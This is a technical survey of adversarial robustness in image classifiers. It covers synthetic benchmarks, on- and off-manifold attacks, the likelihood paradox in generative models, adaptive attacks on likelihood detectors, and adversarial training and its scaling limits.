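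Knowledge of the distribution still helps on the spheres, provided it is used to build the classifier rather than to set a rejection threshold. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) links every pair of points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above √2. Two random points on the inner sphere are about √2 apart, so they are linked, while points on the outer sphere remain isolated. The pattern of links gives a robust classifier. Nearest-neighbour classification also relies on where the data lies, but it fails because a point on the outer sphere is typically closer to points on the inner sphere (1.64) than to others on its own (1.84).

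The distance of 0.18 is small compared with the sphere but not with the gap between the classes. The ideal boundary, at radius 1.15, is 0.15 from the inner sphere, so an attacker allowed to leave the sphere could fool even the ideal classifier with a change smaller than 0.18.

### Faces and digits with a computable optimal classifier

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, made artificial data that looks much more like real images. They started from CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits, and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. For each task, such as telling smiling faces from others, they fitted a separate density model to each class. Each model is a mixture of bell-shaped clusters that are broad in a few directions (ten for faces, six for digits) and thin in all the others. They drew new training and test images from these models, producing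 12 face datasets and three digit datasets. The images are somewhat blurry but realistic, and the exact likelihood of any image under each class is easy to compute.

They proved that the robustness of the optimal classifier depends on how thin the clusters are. If all clusters are equally thin, the optimal classifier picks the class whose nearest cluster is closer, and the attacker must cover about half the gap between the classes. If one class is much thinner than the other in some direction, the boundary lies very close to the thin class. This can happen in any number of dimensions, including one. Suppose class A follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and class B one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The optimal boundary is at about 0.03, although the means are 1 apart. An attacker who moves an input from 0 to 0.04 changes the answer to B. A likelihood threshold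 would probably accept the moved input, because over a third of B's legitimate inputs are less likely.

Richardson and Weiss confirmed this on the faces. When all clusters were equally thin, an attacker needed an average L2 change of 3.3 to make the optimal classifier mistake a man for a woman or the reverse. When they added one broad cluster of outliers to each class, an average change of 0.9 was enough. In these images, a change of 3 is obvious, while one below 1.5 is almost invisible. A generative classifier with a perfect model of the data can therefore be as fragile as an ordinary network.

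They then trained other classifiers on the datasets with equally thin clusters, where a robust and accurate classifier is known to exist. These were a convolutional network, the standard design for images, and support vector machines (SVMs), which are trained to find the boundary with the widest margin. A linear SVM has a flat boundary, while an RBF SVM classifies an input by its similarity to selected training examples. The table gives the average L2 change that a successful attack needed.

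| Task | Optimal classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup or not | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digit 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digit 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The convolutional network was highly accurate on all 15 datasets but more fragile than the optimal classifier on every one. Wider networks, deeper networks and networks trained on up to a million images were no better. Adversarial training with TRADES, which has an adjustable trade-off between accuracy and robustness, produced a robust network at only one of the settings tried, and that network was clearly less accurate than both the optimal classifier and the RBF SVM.

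This is strong evidence that ordinary training can miss a robust boundary even when one exists. It is weaker evidence for modelling the data, because the RBF SVM does not estimate a density. The SVM's robustness may also be overstated. Richardson and Weiss attacked it mainly with a simple gradient method, although they report similar results from repeating some of the tests with the stronger attack used on the network. On the eyeglasses task, the SVM still classified 22% of the attacked images correctly even though the attack had no size limit, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. The averages in the table also leave out failed attacks.

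### Attacks on and off the data manifold

On the spheres, attacks succeeded without leaving the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared such attacks with ordinary ones on images of letters. They rendered the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each one at random. Since they wrote the generator, they knew the manifold exactly.

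To test whether ordinary attacks leave the manifold, they let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, then searched for the legitimate image closest to the attacked one. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved away from the manifold nearly at a right angle. They attribute this to the gradient, because if a well-trained classifier has a low loss all along the manifold, the loss can rise quickly only in directions that leave it.

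This result favours purification, since finding the nearest legitimate image would undo the attack. But Stutz and colleagues gave the search the correct letter and font, which a real defender would not know. A defender would have to search every letter, and the nearest image might then belong to the wrong class.

Almost any perturbation of pixels also leaves the manifold. For a given letter and font, the images vary in only six ways, while each image has 784 pixels. On average, less than 1% of the squared length of a random perturbation lies along the manifold, yet random noise is far less harmful than an attack. A defender can therefore use the result to decide where to look for attacks, but it does not explain why they work.

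For attacks on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues changed the letter's position, shear, scale and rotation instead of its pixels. They found legitimate-looking letters that the network misread, although these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before, and only adversarial training clearly reduced their success rate.

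On-manifold adversarial examples are thus ordinary mistakes that an attacker has sought out, and anything that improves accuracy makes them rarer. Training on them also improved accuracy, especially when there were few training images. Ordinary adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the model also having to learn noise patterns that never occur in legitimate images.

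They found similar patterns for handwritten characters, clothing and faces, where they had to approximate the manifold with a generative model for each class. These models were less accurate for clothing and faces, so the link between test error and on-manifold attacks was weaker for clothing, and many of the attacked faces looked unrealistic. When they used one generative model for all classes, some on-manifold attacks changed the true class, and training on them no longer helped.

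### The same task with differently distributed inputs

Robustness can also change when the task stays the same and only the form of the inputs changes. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui et al., 2019) starts from the fact that transforming all inputs reversibly leaves the best possible accuracy unchanged, because a classifier can undo the transformation. The classifier's robustness may still change, because the transformation alters the distances between inputs.

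In one example, inputs are spread evenly over the d-dimensional unit cube. If the class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds one half, an L∞ attack with budget ε succeeds on a share 2ε of inputs. If the class depends on whether the sum of all coordinates exceeds d/2, the attack succeeds on a share of at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). With the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, these shares are 6% for the first task and at least 91% for the second, although a perfect classifier exists for both.

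Ding and colleagues then altered real images so that people could still recognise them, and trained and tested networks separately on each version. Smoothing the MNIST digits, which turns sharp edges into shades of grey, lowered the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks from 95.1% to 83.1% at a budget of 0.3. Ordinarily trained networks still reached 99.0% on unattacked images. They also increased the saturation of CIFAR-10 images, which pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1. At a moderate level, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 79.4%, while the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks fell only from 95.0% to 92.9%. At full saturation, robust accuracy was 79.7%, but the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks was only 80.3%, so the images had lost useful information. Changing the brightness of CIFAR-10 images also affected robust accuracy, so lighting may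 influence published scores.

The two strategies can be compared directly on fully saturated images, where every legitimate pixel is exactly 0 or 1. A defender who knows this can recover the original from an attacked image by rounding, as long as no pixel has changed by half or more. Rounding is therefore a perfect purifier here, and the ordinary network would have a robust accuracy of 80.3% on the rounded images. Adversarial training came within 0.6 percentage points of this without being given the rule. On digits reduced to black and white, rounding gives 98.5% and adversarial training 98.1%. When the structure of the data is this simple, adversarial training comes close to what a perfect model of the data would achieve.

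The reason for the sensitivity is not fully clear. It seems to have little to do with the limits on pixel values, which leave an attacker less room to change saturated pixels, because letting the attack go below 0 or above 1 made little difference. Distances between classes explain only part of it. When Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of black-and-white digits until their classes were as close together as those of smoothed digits, robust accuracy was 98.5% on the black-and-white digits and 89.6% on the smoothed ones.

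### How far the results carry over to natural images

The experiments on spheres and letters suggest different answers to whether attacks lie off the manifold, largely because the two manifolds differ so much in dimension. A sphere in 500 dimensions is itself 499-dimensional, so an attacker can move in almost any direction without leaving it, whereas the manifold of letters has only six dimensions. Natural images seem closer to the letters. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the images in one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 10 to 20 effective dimensions out of 3,072.

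They also measured which inputs a network accepts. Starting from random noise, they followed the gradient until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was over 90% confident that the image showed, for example, a cat. These images varied in about 3,060 dimensions. Some of this variety may come from the random starting points, but the network clearly accepts a vast range of images that nobody would call cats. Across 18 networks, those that accepted a lower-dimensional set of images had higher robust accuracy, although even the most robust ones accepted far more than natural images. This supports the premise that decision boundaries are poorly constrained away from the data, but it does not show that the excess dimensions cause the vulnerability. In a simplified model that Salvatore and colleagues use to argue for a causal link, a random point is about 7 away from the accepted region in L2 distance even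 if that region fills all 3,072 dimensions, whereas the usual limit of 8/255 on perturbations allows a distance of at most 1.7.

The limit derived for the spheres also carries over poorly to MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of MNIST digits but is on average 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 1.4% and an estimated average distance of 5.0. On real digits, a network can therefore become much more robust without becoming more accurate, as Stutz and colleagues' results for off-manifold attacks suggest.

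The failure of ordinary training seems to carry over better to real images. Richardson and Weiss repeated their comparison on CelebA faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and again it took much larger changes to fool the RBF SVM than the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, however, the SVM's clean accuracy was 7% lower on average. Nobody knows whether the optimal classifier for real photographs is robust.

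Natural images may also contain the fragile but predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues blame for adversarial examples. They found that a network became robust when trained on artificial data without such patterns. Richardson and Weiss, however, found fragile networks even on data whose optimal classifier does not depend on such patterns, so the patterns cannot be the only cause. Estimates of the dimension of natural image classes are low, but they mainly reflect the directions in which photographs vary most, so they do not rule out fragile patterns in directions where photographs vary little.

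## Whether models of the data give attacked inputs a low probability

Nobody knows the true distribution of natural images, so researchers train a model of it and measure the likelihood the model assigns to attacked images. If the argument for modelling legitimate data is right, these likelihoods should be low. They are low for some models and attacks, but in other cases the model assigns higher likelihoods to the attacked images than to the originals.

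### Attacked photographs under a pixel-by-pixel model

An early measurement in favour of the prediction comes from Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*. They trained a PixelCNN on unattacked CIFAR-10 photographs. This network goes through an image row by row and predicts each colour value from the values before it, so the likelihood of the whole image is a product of predictions:

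p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · … · p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Researchers usually report an image's probability under a model in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x)/n, where n is the number of colour values in the image. This is roughly how many bits a compression program based on the model would need to store each colour value, so a lower number means a more likely image.

Song and colleagues then attacked a classifier that had 92% accuracy, using four standard methods and an L∞ budget of 8/255. The likelihoods that the PixelCNN assigned to the images fell systematically, although its training data contained no attacked images. To turn this into a test, they ranked each input's likelihood against those of the training images, so that an input less likely than 99% of them gets a p-value of about 0.01. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected, while those of attacked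 images clustered near 0. The effect was strongest for attacks that use most of the budget, such as projected gradient descent, and weaker for DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood. Of 10,000 noisy images, 9,874 needed more than 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 175 of 10,000 clean ones. The classifier still got 87.3% of the noisy images right. The PixelCNN is sensitive to noise in general, so a low likelihood doesn't mean that the classifier will misclassify the image.

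The attacks in this experiment also targeted only the classifier and were not designed to keep the likelihood normal. Song and colleagues observe that the PixelCNN is "only sensitive in one direction", meaning that it is easy to detect changes that make an image less likely but harder to detect those that make it more likely. They built a purifier on the same model, and Athalye and colleagues later cut its accuracy to 9% with an adaptive attack.

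### Foreign images that are more likely than the training data

A greater difficulty came from images that nobody had attacked. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, worked mainly with Glow, a flow model. Flow models use a reversible function f to turn an image x into a code z that follows a simple bell curve. Their likelihood is exact:

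log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The table gives the average bits per dimension for images from the same collection as the training data and for images from a different one.

| Training data | Test images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

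A model trained on the animal and vehicle photographs in CIFAR-10 gives pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than new photographs of the kind it was trained on. The gap is about 1.1 bits per colour value, or 3,300 bits for a whole image. Researchers call this the likelihood paradox. It also occurred in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNNs, the type of model that Song and colleagues used, and averaging five flow models made no difference. A model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than new pictures of house numbers.

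Nalisnick and colleagues explain the paradox with an approximation. Suppose the training data and the foreign data have the same mean, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of log p at that mean. The average log-likelihood of the foreign data then exceeds that of the training data by about

½ · Tr( H · (Σ_foreign − Σ_training) )

where each Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how much the pixels vary. If the log-density curves downwards from the mean, H is negative, and data that varies less gets a higher likelihood. House numbers do vary less. Their variances in the three colour channels, summed over all pixels, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. In the words of the paper, the house numbers simply "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicts that moving all pixels towards mid-grey makes an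 image more likely. Images of a single colour were the most likely of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

This result is compatible with that of Song and colleagues. In a smooth image, neighbouring pixels are easy to predict from one another, so a pixel-level model gives the image a high likelihood. A faint perturbation makes the pixels less predictable and lowers the likelihood. House numbers are smoother than typical photographs, so their likelihood is higher. In both cases the likelihood mostly reflects local texture rather than what the picture shows.

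### The most likely inputs are not typical ones

In the one-dimensional example, a likelihood threshold worked well because the most likely input, 0, was also an ordinary one. In high dimensions, the most likely input is no longer ordinary. Suppose an input has 3,072 numbers, each drawn from N(0,1). The density is highest at the centre, where every number is 0, and is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at a typical sample. But almost all samples are at a distance of about 55 from the centre, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, and fewer than one in a trillion is closer than 50. The region near the centre has so little volume that it contains almost no probability, despite its high density.

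*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes testing whether inputs belong to the typical set, the region where samples actually fall. The test compares the inputs' likelihood with the distribution of likelihoods that the model gives to legitimate data, so both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods count as evidence against an input. It detected the foreign images in several cases where a simple threshold had failed.

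Another remedy is to use the ratio of two likelihoods. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that a likelihood threshold is the best possible detector if foreign inputs are spread uniformly over the input space. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, because the density of the foreign inputs is then constant, and a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on the likelihood alone. Images of house numbers are far from uniformly spread, so detecting them this way requires a second density. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) describes methods that get this density from a background model, and others that correct for an image's complexity, measured by its size after compression with a general-purpose compressor such as PNG.

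These remedies were designed for data that differs by accident. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that they all base the decision on one or a few numbers, so an attacker only has to keep those numbers normal. In the example with 3,072 numbers, moving an input by a distance of 5 at right angles to the line from the centre changes its distance from the centre by only 0.2. That is well within the natural variation, so a typicality test would not detect the change.

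### Why a nearly perfect model gives no guarantee

A model of each class might do better than a single model of all the data. To classify well, it must give an image a lower likelihood under the wrong class than under the right one, so an attacked image might have a low likelihood under the class it is mistaken for. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, asked whether this can be guaranteed for a model q very close to the true distribution p. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log p(x,y) − log q(x,y) over data from p, and required it to be small in both directions.

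An undetectable error must lie where the model's density is high. Such regions can occupy only a small volume, since the total probability is one, but this does not guarantee that an attacker with a small budget will rarely reach one. High-dimensional volume lies mostly near the edge, which is also the reason behind Pal and colleagues' first theorem. In 3,072 dimensions, widening a ball from radius 1 to 1.01 multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion.

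Fetaya and colleagues turn this into a counterexample. With numbers filled in, it works as follows.

1. One in 10,000 inputs of class A is spread evenly over the ball of radius 1. The rest lie in a thin shell around it, between radius 1 and 1.01.
2. One in a million inputs of class B lies in the same ball, and the rest lie in a distant shell between radius 2 and 3. Both classes are equally common, so an input in the ball belongs to A with a probability of 99%.
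3. The model is exactly right about B, but it spreads A evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.01. Nearly all of that volume is in the thin shell, so the model expects almost no A inputs in the inner ball and confidently assigns any input there to B.
4. An attacker takes an input of class A from the thin shell and moves it inwards by at most 0.01. The true class is still A, but the model now answers B, and the likelihood it gives the input has risen about 19 million times.

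The attack works on almost half of all inputs. Yet the KL divergence is only about 0.001 in one direction and even smaller in the other, because the model is badly wrong only in a region that contains one legitimate input in 20,000. Fetaya and colleagues prove that such a case exists for any required closeness, budget and level of confidence, given enough dimensions.

This result rules out a general guarantee for detectors that reject only low likelihoods. A two-sided test would stop this attack, because few legitimate inputs have such a high likelihood. The data is also artificial, and the proof does not show that photographs have the same structure.

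### Flow models under attack

Fetaya and colleagues also trained flow models of each class on real images, and found that the usual training objective barely improves when the models get the class right. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to saves at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, while encoding a CIFAR-10 image takes over 10,000. With this objective alone, the model classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adding a classification objective raised accuracy to 83.2% and 84.0% in two versions, but it also raised the average encoding length from 3.47 bits per dimension to about 3.53. The conflict was sharper for a PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, whose accuracy rose from 25.5% to 85.8% while its encoding length rose from 3.05 to 3.34 bits per dimension.

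Even an accurate model of this kind does not give a mislabelled image an unusually low probability. To assign 99.999% probability to the right class among ten, the model needs a log-likelihood gap of only about 20 bits between the right class and each wrong one. The log-likelihoods of ordinary images vary by far more than that, so a likelihood threshold cannot detect a gap that small.

The researchers next attacked the two model versions with the added objective, using a likelihood threshold as a detector. The Carlini–Wagner attack follows gradients. The boundary attack uses only the model's outputs. It starts from an image that already produces the desired output and moves towards the image under attack while keeping that output. For the adaptive versions of these attacks, the researchers added a penalty to the Carlini–Wagner attack for exceeding the detection threshold. In the boundary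 attack, they treated "rejected" as an extra class and started from a real image of another class. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier undetected, within an L2 budget of 1.5 for MNIST and 33/255 for CIFAR-10. Ranges cover the two model versions.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, classifier only | 0–1% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, adaptive | 14–17% | 3–6% |
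| Boundary, classifier only | 36–43% | 67–72% |
| Boundary, adaptive | 0% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the adaptive boundary attack always succeeded, even with a detection threshold strict enough to reject 21.4% of legitimate test images. The detector would have looked nearly perfect if it had been tested only against the Carlini–Wagner attack. When an attack that doesn't use gradients does so much better than one that does, the gradients probably point the search in the wrong direction, which is a sign of gradient masking.

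To find out why the two datasets differ, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. On MNIST, the blends had a lower likelihood than the originals, and only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs stayed above the detection threshold at every proportion. On CIFAR-10, all 1,179 pairs did, and the blends were on average slightly more likely than real photographs. That higher likelihood would follow from the variance argument of Nalisnick and colleagues, since averaging two unrelated images lowers the contrast. An attacker can therefore move from one class to another on CIFAR-10 without crossing a region of low likelihood.

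They traced the difference to detail that has nothing to do with the class. Knowing that an image shows a 7 lets us predict most of its pixels, but knowing that it shows a cat leaves the pose, the background and the lighting open. When they put MNIST digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10 photographs, the model still classified 98% correctly, but it needed 4.58 bits per dimension instead of 1.10, and it again gave blends at least as high a likelihood as real images. The failure can therefore occur even when classification is easy. A good result on plain digits is weak evidence about photographs, where most of the likelihood depends on things other than the class.

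### A density hidden in an ordinary classifier

The most direct conflict with the prediction comes from *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, in which Beadini and Masi read a model of the data out of an ordinary classifier. Such a classifier computes a score sₖ for each class k and turns the scores into probabilities, p(y|x) = exp(s_y) / Σₖ exp(sₖ). The denominator normally has no meaning of its own, but it can serve as an unnormalised density:

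p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(sₖ)

E(x) is called the energy, and a low energy means a high probability. The constant Z is unknown, but it is the same for every input, so it does not affect comparisons.

They attacked classifiers with untargeted projected gradient descent, which counts any wrong answer as a success, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The attacked images had much lower energies than natural ones, so by this measure they were more likely, and the gap grew with the number of attack steps. A threshold that rejected inputs for being too likely caught 98.4% of the attacks on CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate of 1.6%. It caught 85.5% of attacks by a stronger variant of projected gradient descent.

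Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, explain the low energies by rewriting the loss that the attack maximises:

−log p(y|x) = E(x,y) − E(x), where E(x,y) = −s_y

The attack can raise the loss by lowering the true class's score, which increases E(x,y), or by raising other scores, which lowers E(x). Suppose the true class has a score of 10 and the others have 0, so E(x) is about −10. If the attack lowers the true score to 5, a wrong score of 6 is enough to change the answer. But the loss keeps growing as the wrong score rises, so the attack may push that score to 30, which lowers E(x) to about −30.

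An attack's effect on energy depends on its objective. A targeted attack, which seeks a particular wrong class t, minimises E(x,t) − E(x) and so tends to raise the energy E(x). Mirza and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with a targeted version of projected gradient descent. The Carlini–Wagner attack only has to raise a wrong class's score above the true class's, and the energies of its images completely overlapped with those of natural images.

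So an image can be improbable under a PixelCNN and highly probable under the hidden density. Song and colleagues also used projected gradient descent, so the main difference is in the models. A PixelCNN is fitted to the data, and the attack on the classifier does not involve it. The hidden density is computed from the same scores that the attack manipulates. Ordinary training does not fit this density to the data, because adding a constant c to all of an input's scores multiplies the hidden p(x) by exp(c) without changing the classifier's answer or its training loss. Mirza and colleagues therefore say that attacked images are "more likely" only under the classifier's hidden density, and regard them as lying off the data manifold.

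The hidden density is therefore poor evidence about where attacked images lie in the true distribution, though it is better evidence about detectors. Beadini and Masi changed the attack to maximise the loss plus 1.2 · E(x), a term that penalises low energies. The energies of attacked and natural images then largely overlapped, and the classifier's accuracy still fell to zero.

Attackers can also search for adversarial examples in regions where legitimate data is likely. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) used generative models and, separately, the main directions of variation in the training images to keep attacks close to an approximate data manifold. These attacks succeeded more often than ordinary off-manifold ones. However, *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) cautions that without knowing the true process that generated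 the data, nobody can be certain whether a perturbed image is inside the distribution.

### Diffusion and flow models since 2025

The paradox has persisted in better density models than those in the early experiments, which were weak by current standards. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than it gives CIFAR-10 images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that exact likelihoods from diffusion models have the same weakness, so the cause is not merely that diffusion likelihoods are often bounds.

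A common measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it gives a random foreign or attacked input a higher suspicion score than a random legitimate one, where 0.5 is guessing. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* cites values below 0.1 for flow models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers. Reversing the scores would give more than 0.9, but the defender has to know in advance whether high or low likelihoods are suspicious. *FlowGuard* (2026), which uses a flow model to protect an intrusion detector for energy systems, calibrates this choice on the data at hand, and in that setting it flags unusually low likelihoods. The inputs it aims to catch are artificial queries from people trying to copy the intrusion detector, which are quite different from slightly perturbed images.

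Researchers have also tried other signals from diffusion models to detect perturbed images. These models learn the score, the gradient of the log-density, more directly than the density itself. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) builds on earlier evidence that the length of this gradient separates attacked from clean images. *DiffDefense* (2023) instead measured how badly a diffusion model reconstructs an image, and reported an AUROC of at least 0.99 for most of the attacks tested. *EigenScore* (2025) found that the gradient is shorter for house-number images, used as foreign data, than for legitimate images. Like the PixelCNN, diffusion models can therefore be very sensitive to added noise and still rate the wrong kind of picture as normal.

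One possible solution is to model the internal features of a trained network instead of pixels, which removes much of the irrelevant detail. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* reports that likelihoods computed on such features detect out-of-distribution images effectively. Attacked images are a harder test because an attack on a classifier changes its features, and an adaptive attacker can try to find features that produce a wrong label but still have a normal likelihood. The attack on the energy detector did much the same with the classifier's scores. High detection rates against attacks that ignore the detector are therefore weak evidence that likelihoods work as a defence, however good the underlying model is.

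## Attack tests of adversarially trained classifiers

Likelihood detectors often work well until someone attacks the detector itself. Adversarial training trains a classifier on attacks against that same classifier, and outside researchers have been attacking the resulting classifiers since 2017. The classifiers have lost some of their reported accuracy, but far less than many other defences. Critics object that adversarial training only moves the decision boundary.

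### The training procedure

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed perturbation δ, and E averages it over inputs x with their labels y. Nobody can solve either part exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between them. The following round uses the CIFAR-10 settings from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

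1. Take a batch of training images and add a random perturbation to each.
2. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent on each image. Every step moves each colour value by 2/255, and the total change stays within 8/255.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
4. Attack the next batch afresh, because the old perturbations exploited weights that the network no longer has.

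The attack takes most of the compute in adversarial training, because each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a round of training with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary round.

The inner attack also optimizes a slightly wrong objective. A real attacker wants a wrong answer, but the training attack maximizes the loss, because a score that is only right or wrong has no useful gradient. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024) show in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this substitution removes the guarantees of the min-max objective. Suppose there are three classes, and one perturbation lowers the true class's probability to 34% and leaves the others at 33% each. Another lowers it to 45% and raises a single wrong class to 55%. The first has the higher loss (1.08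 compared with 0.80), so the training attack selects it, but only the second changes the answer.

### Natural error and boundary error

Under attack, a classifier can fail on an input in two ways. It may get the input wrong before the attacker does anything, or it may get the input right while the decision boundary passes within ε of it. No input belongs to both groups, so their shares add up:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

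*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates between strips of width ε. The optimal classifier has a boundary between every two strips. Its natural error is zero, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error against attacks of size ε is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary, so attacks can't change its output, and its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

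Their training method, TRADES, replaces the two errors with smooth substitutes and minimises a weighted sum:

min_f E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term is low when the classifier labels clean inputs correctly. The second penalises the largest difference between its answers to x and to any input within the budget. This second term is large where the boundary passes close to x, so lowering it pushes the boundary away from the data. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for two classes, a sum of this form limits how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error, but the version for more than two classes is a heuristic.

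The parameter 1/λ sets the weight of the second term. In the example with strips, a value near zero leaves a boundary wherever the true class changes, while a very large value removes every boundary and produces the constant classifier. On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. Raising it further to 5 increased robust accuracy by only another 6.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only 0.25 points over the whole range, so the severity of the trade-off depends on the task.

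The second term of the TRADES loss needs only legitimate inputs, not their labels, so unlabelled images can also help to place the boundary. To that extent, TRADES already learns from where the data lies, although it never estimates a density.

### Current results

The public leaderboard RobustBench tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. It also lists lower accuracy figures when someone finds a more effective attack. The table gives some of its April 2026 results for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

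| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Original adversarial training (2017) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES (2019) | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Scaled-up training (2024), 79 million weights | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Scaled-up training (2024), largest network | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the two networks in the last rows. The larger one holds the record and has more than 316 million weights. They trained it with 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best RobustBench entry has a robust accuracy of 42.7% and a clean accuracy of 75.2%.

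On ImageNet, researchers usually allow a smaller L∞ budget of 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack from about 59.6% to 71.0%, using a network with a billion weights and about a billion training images. Scale has helped on both datasets, but more than a quarter of images are still misclassified under attacks that most people would barely notice.

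### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much further scale could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss on test images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were unlimited. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The best fits suggest increasing N and D at roughly the same rate. Scaled this way, the network with 79 million weights beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, with the same amount of training computation.

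The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The record network needed a little over 10²¹, so this prediction extrapolates by almost nine orders of magnitude. A more efficient training method would also change the curve.

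To find out what causes the limit, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had fooled the record network. Three members of the team classified the attacked images and then the originals, and their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked ones. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. GPT-4, which also classified the attacked images, would reach 85.3% on the same assumption.

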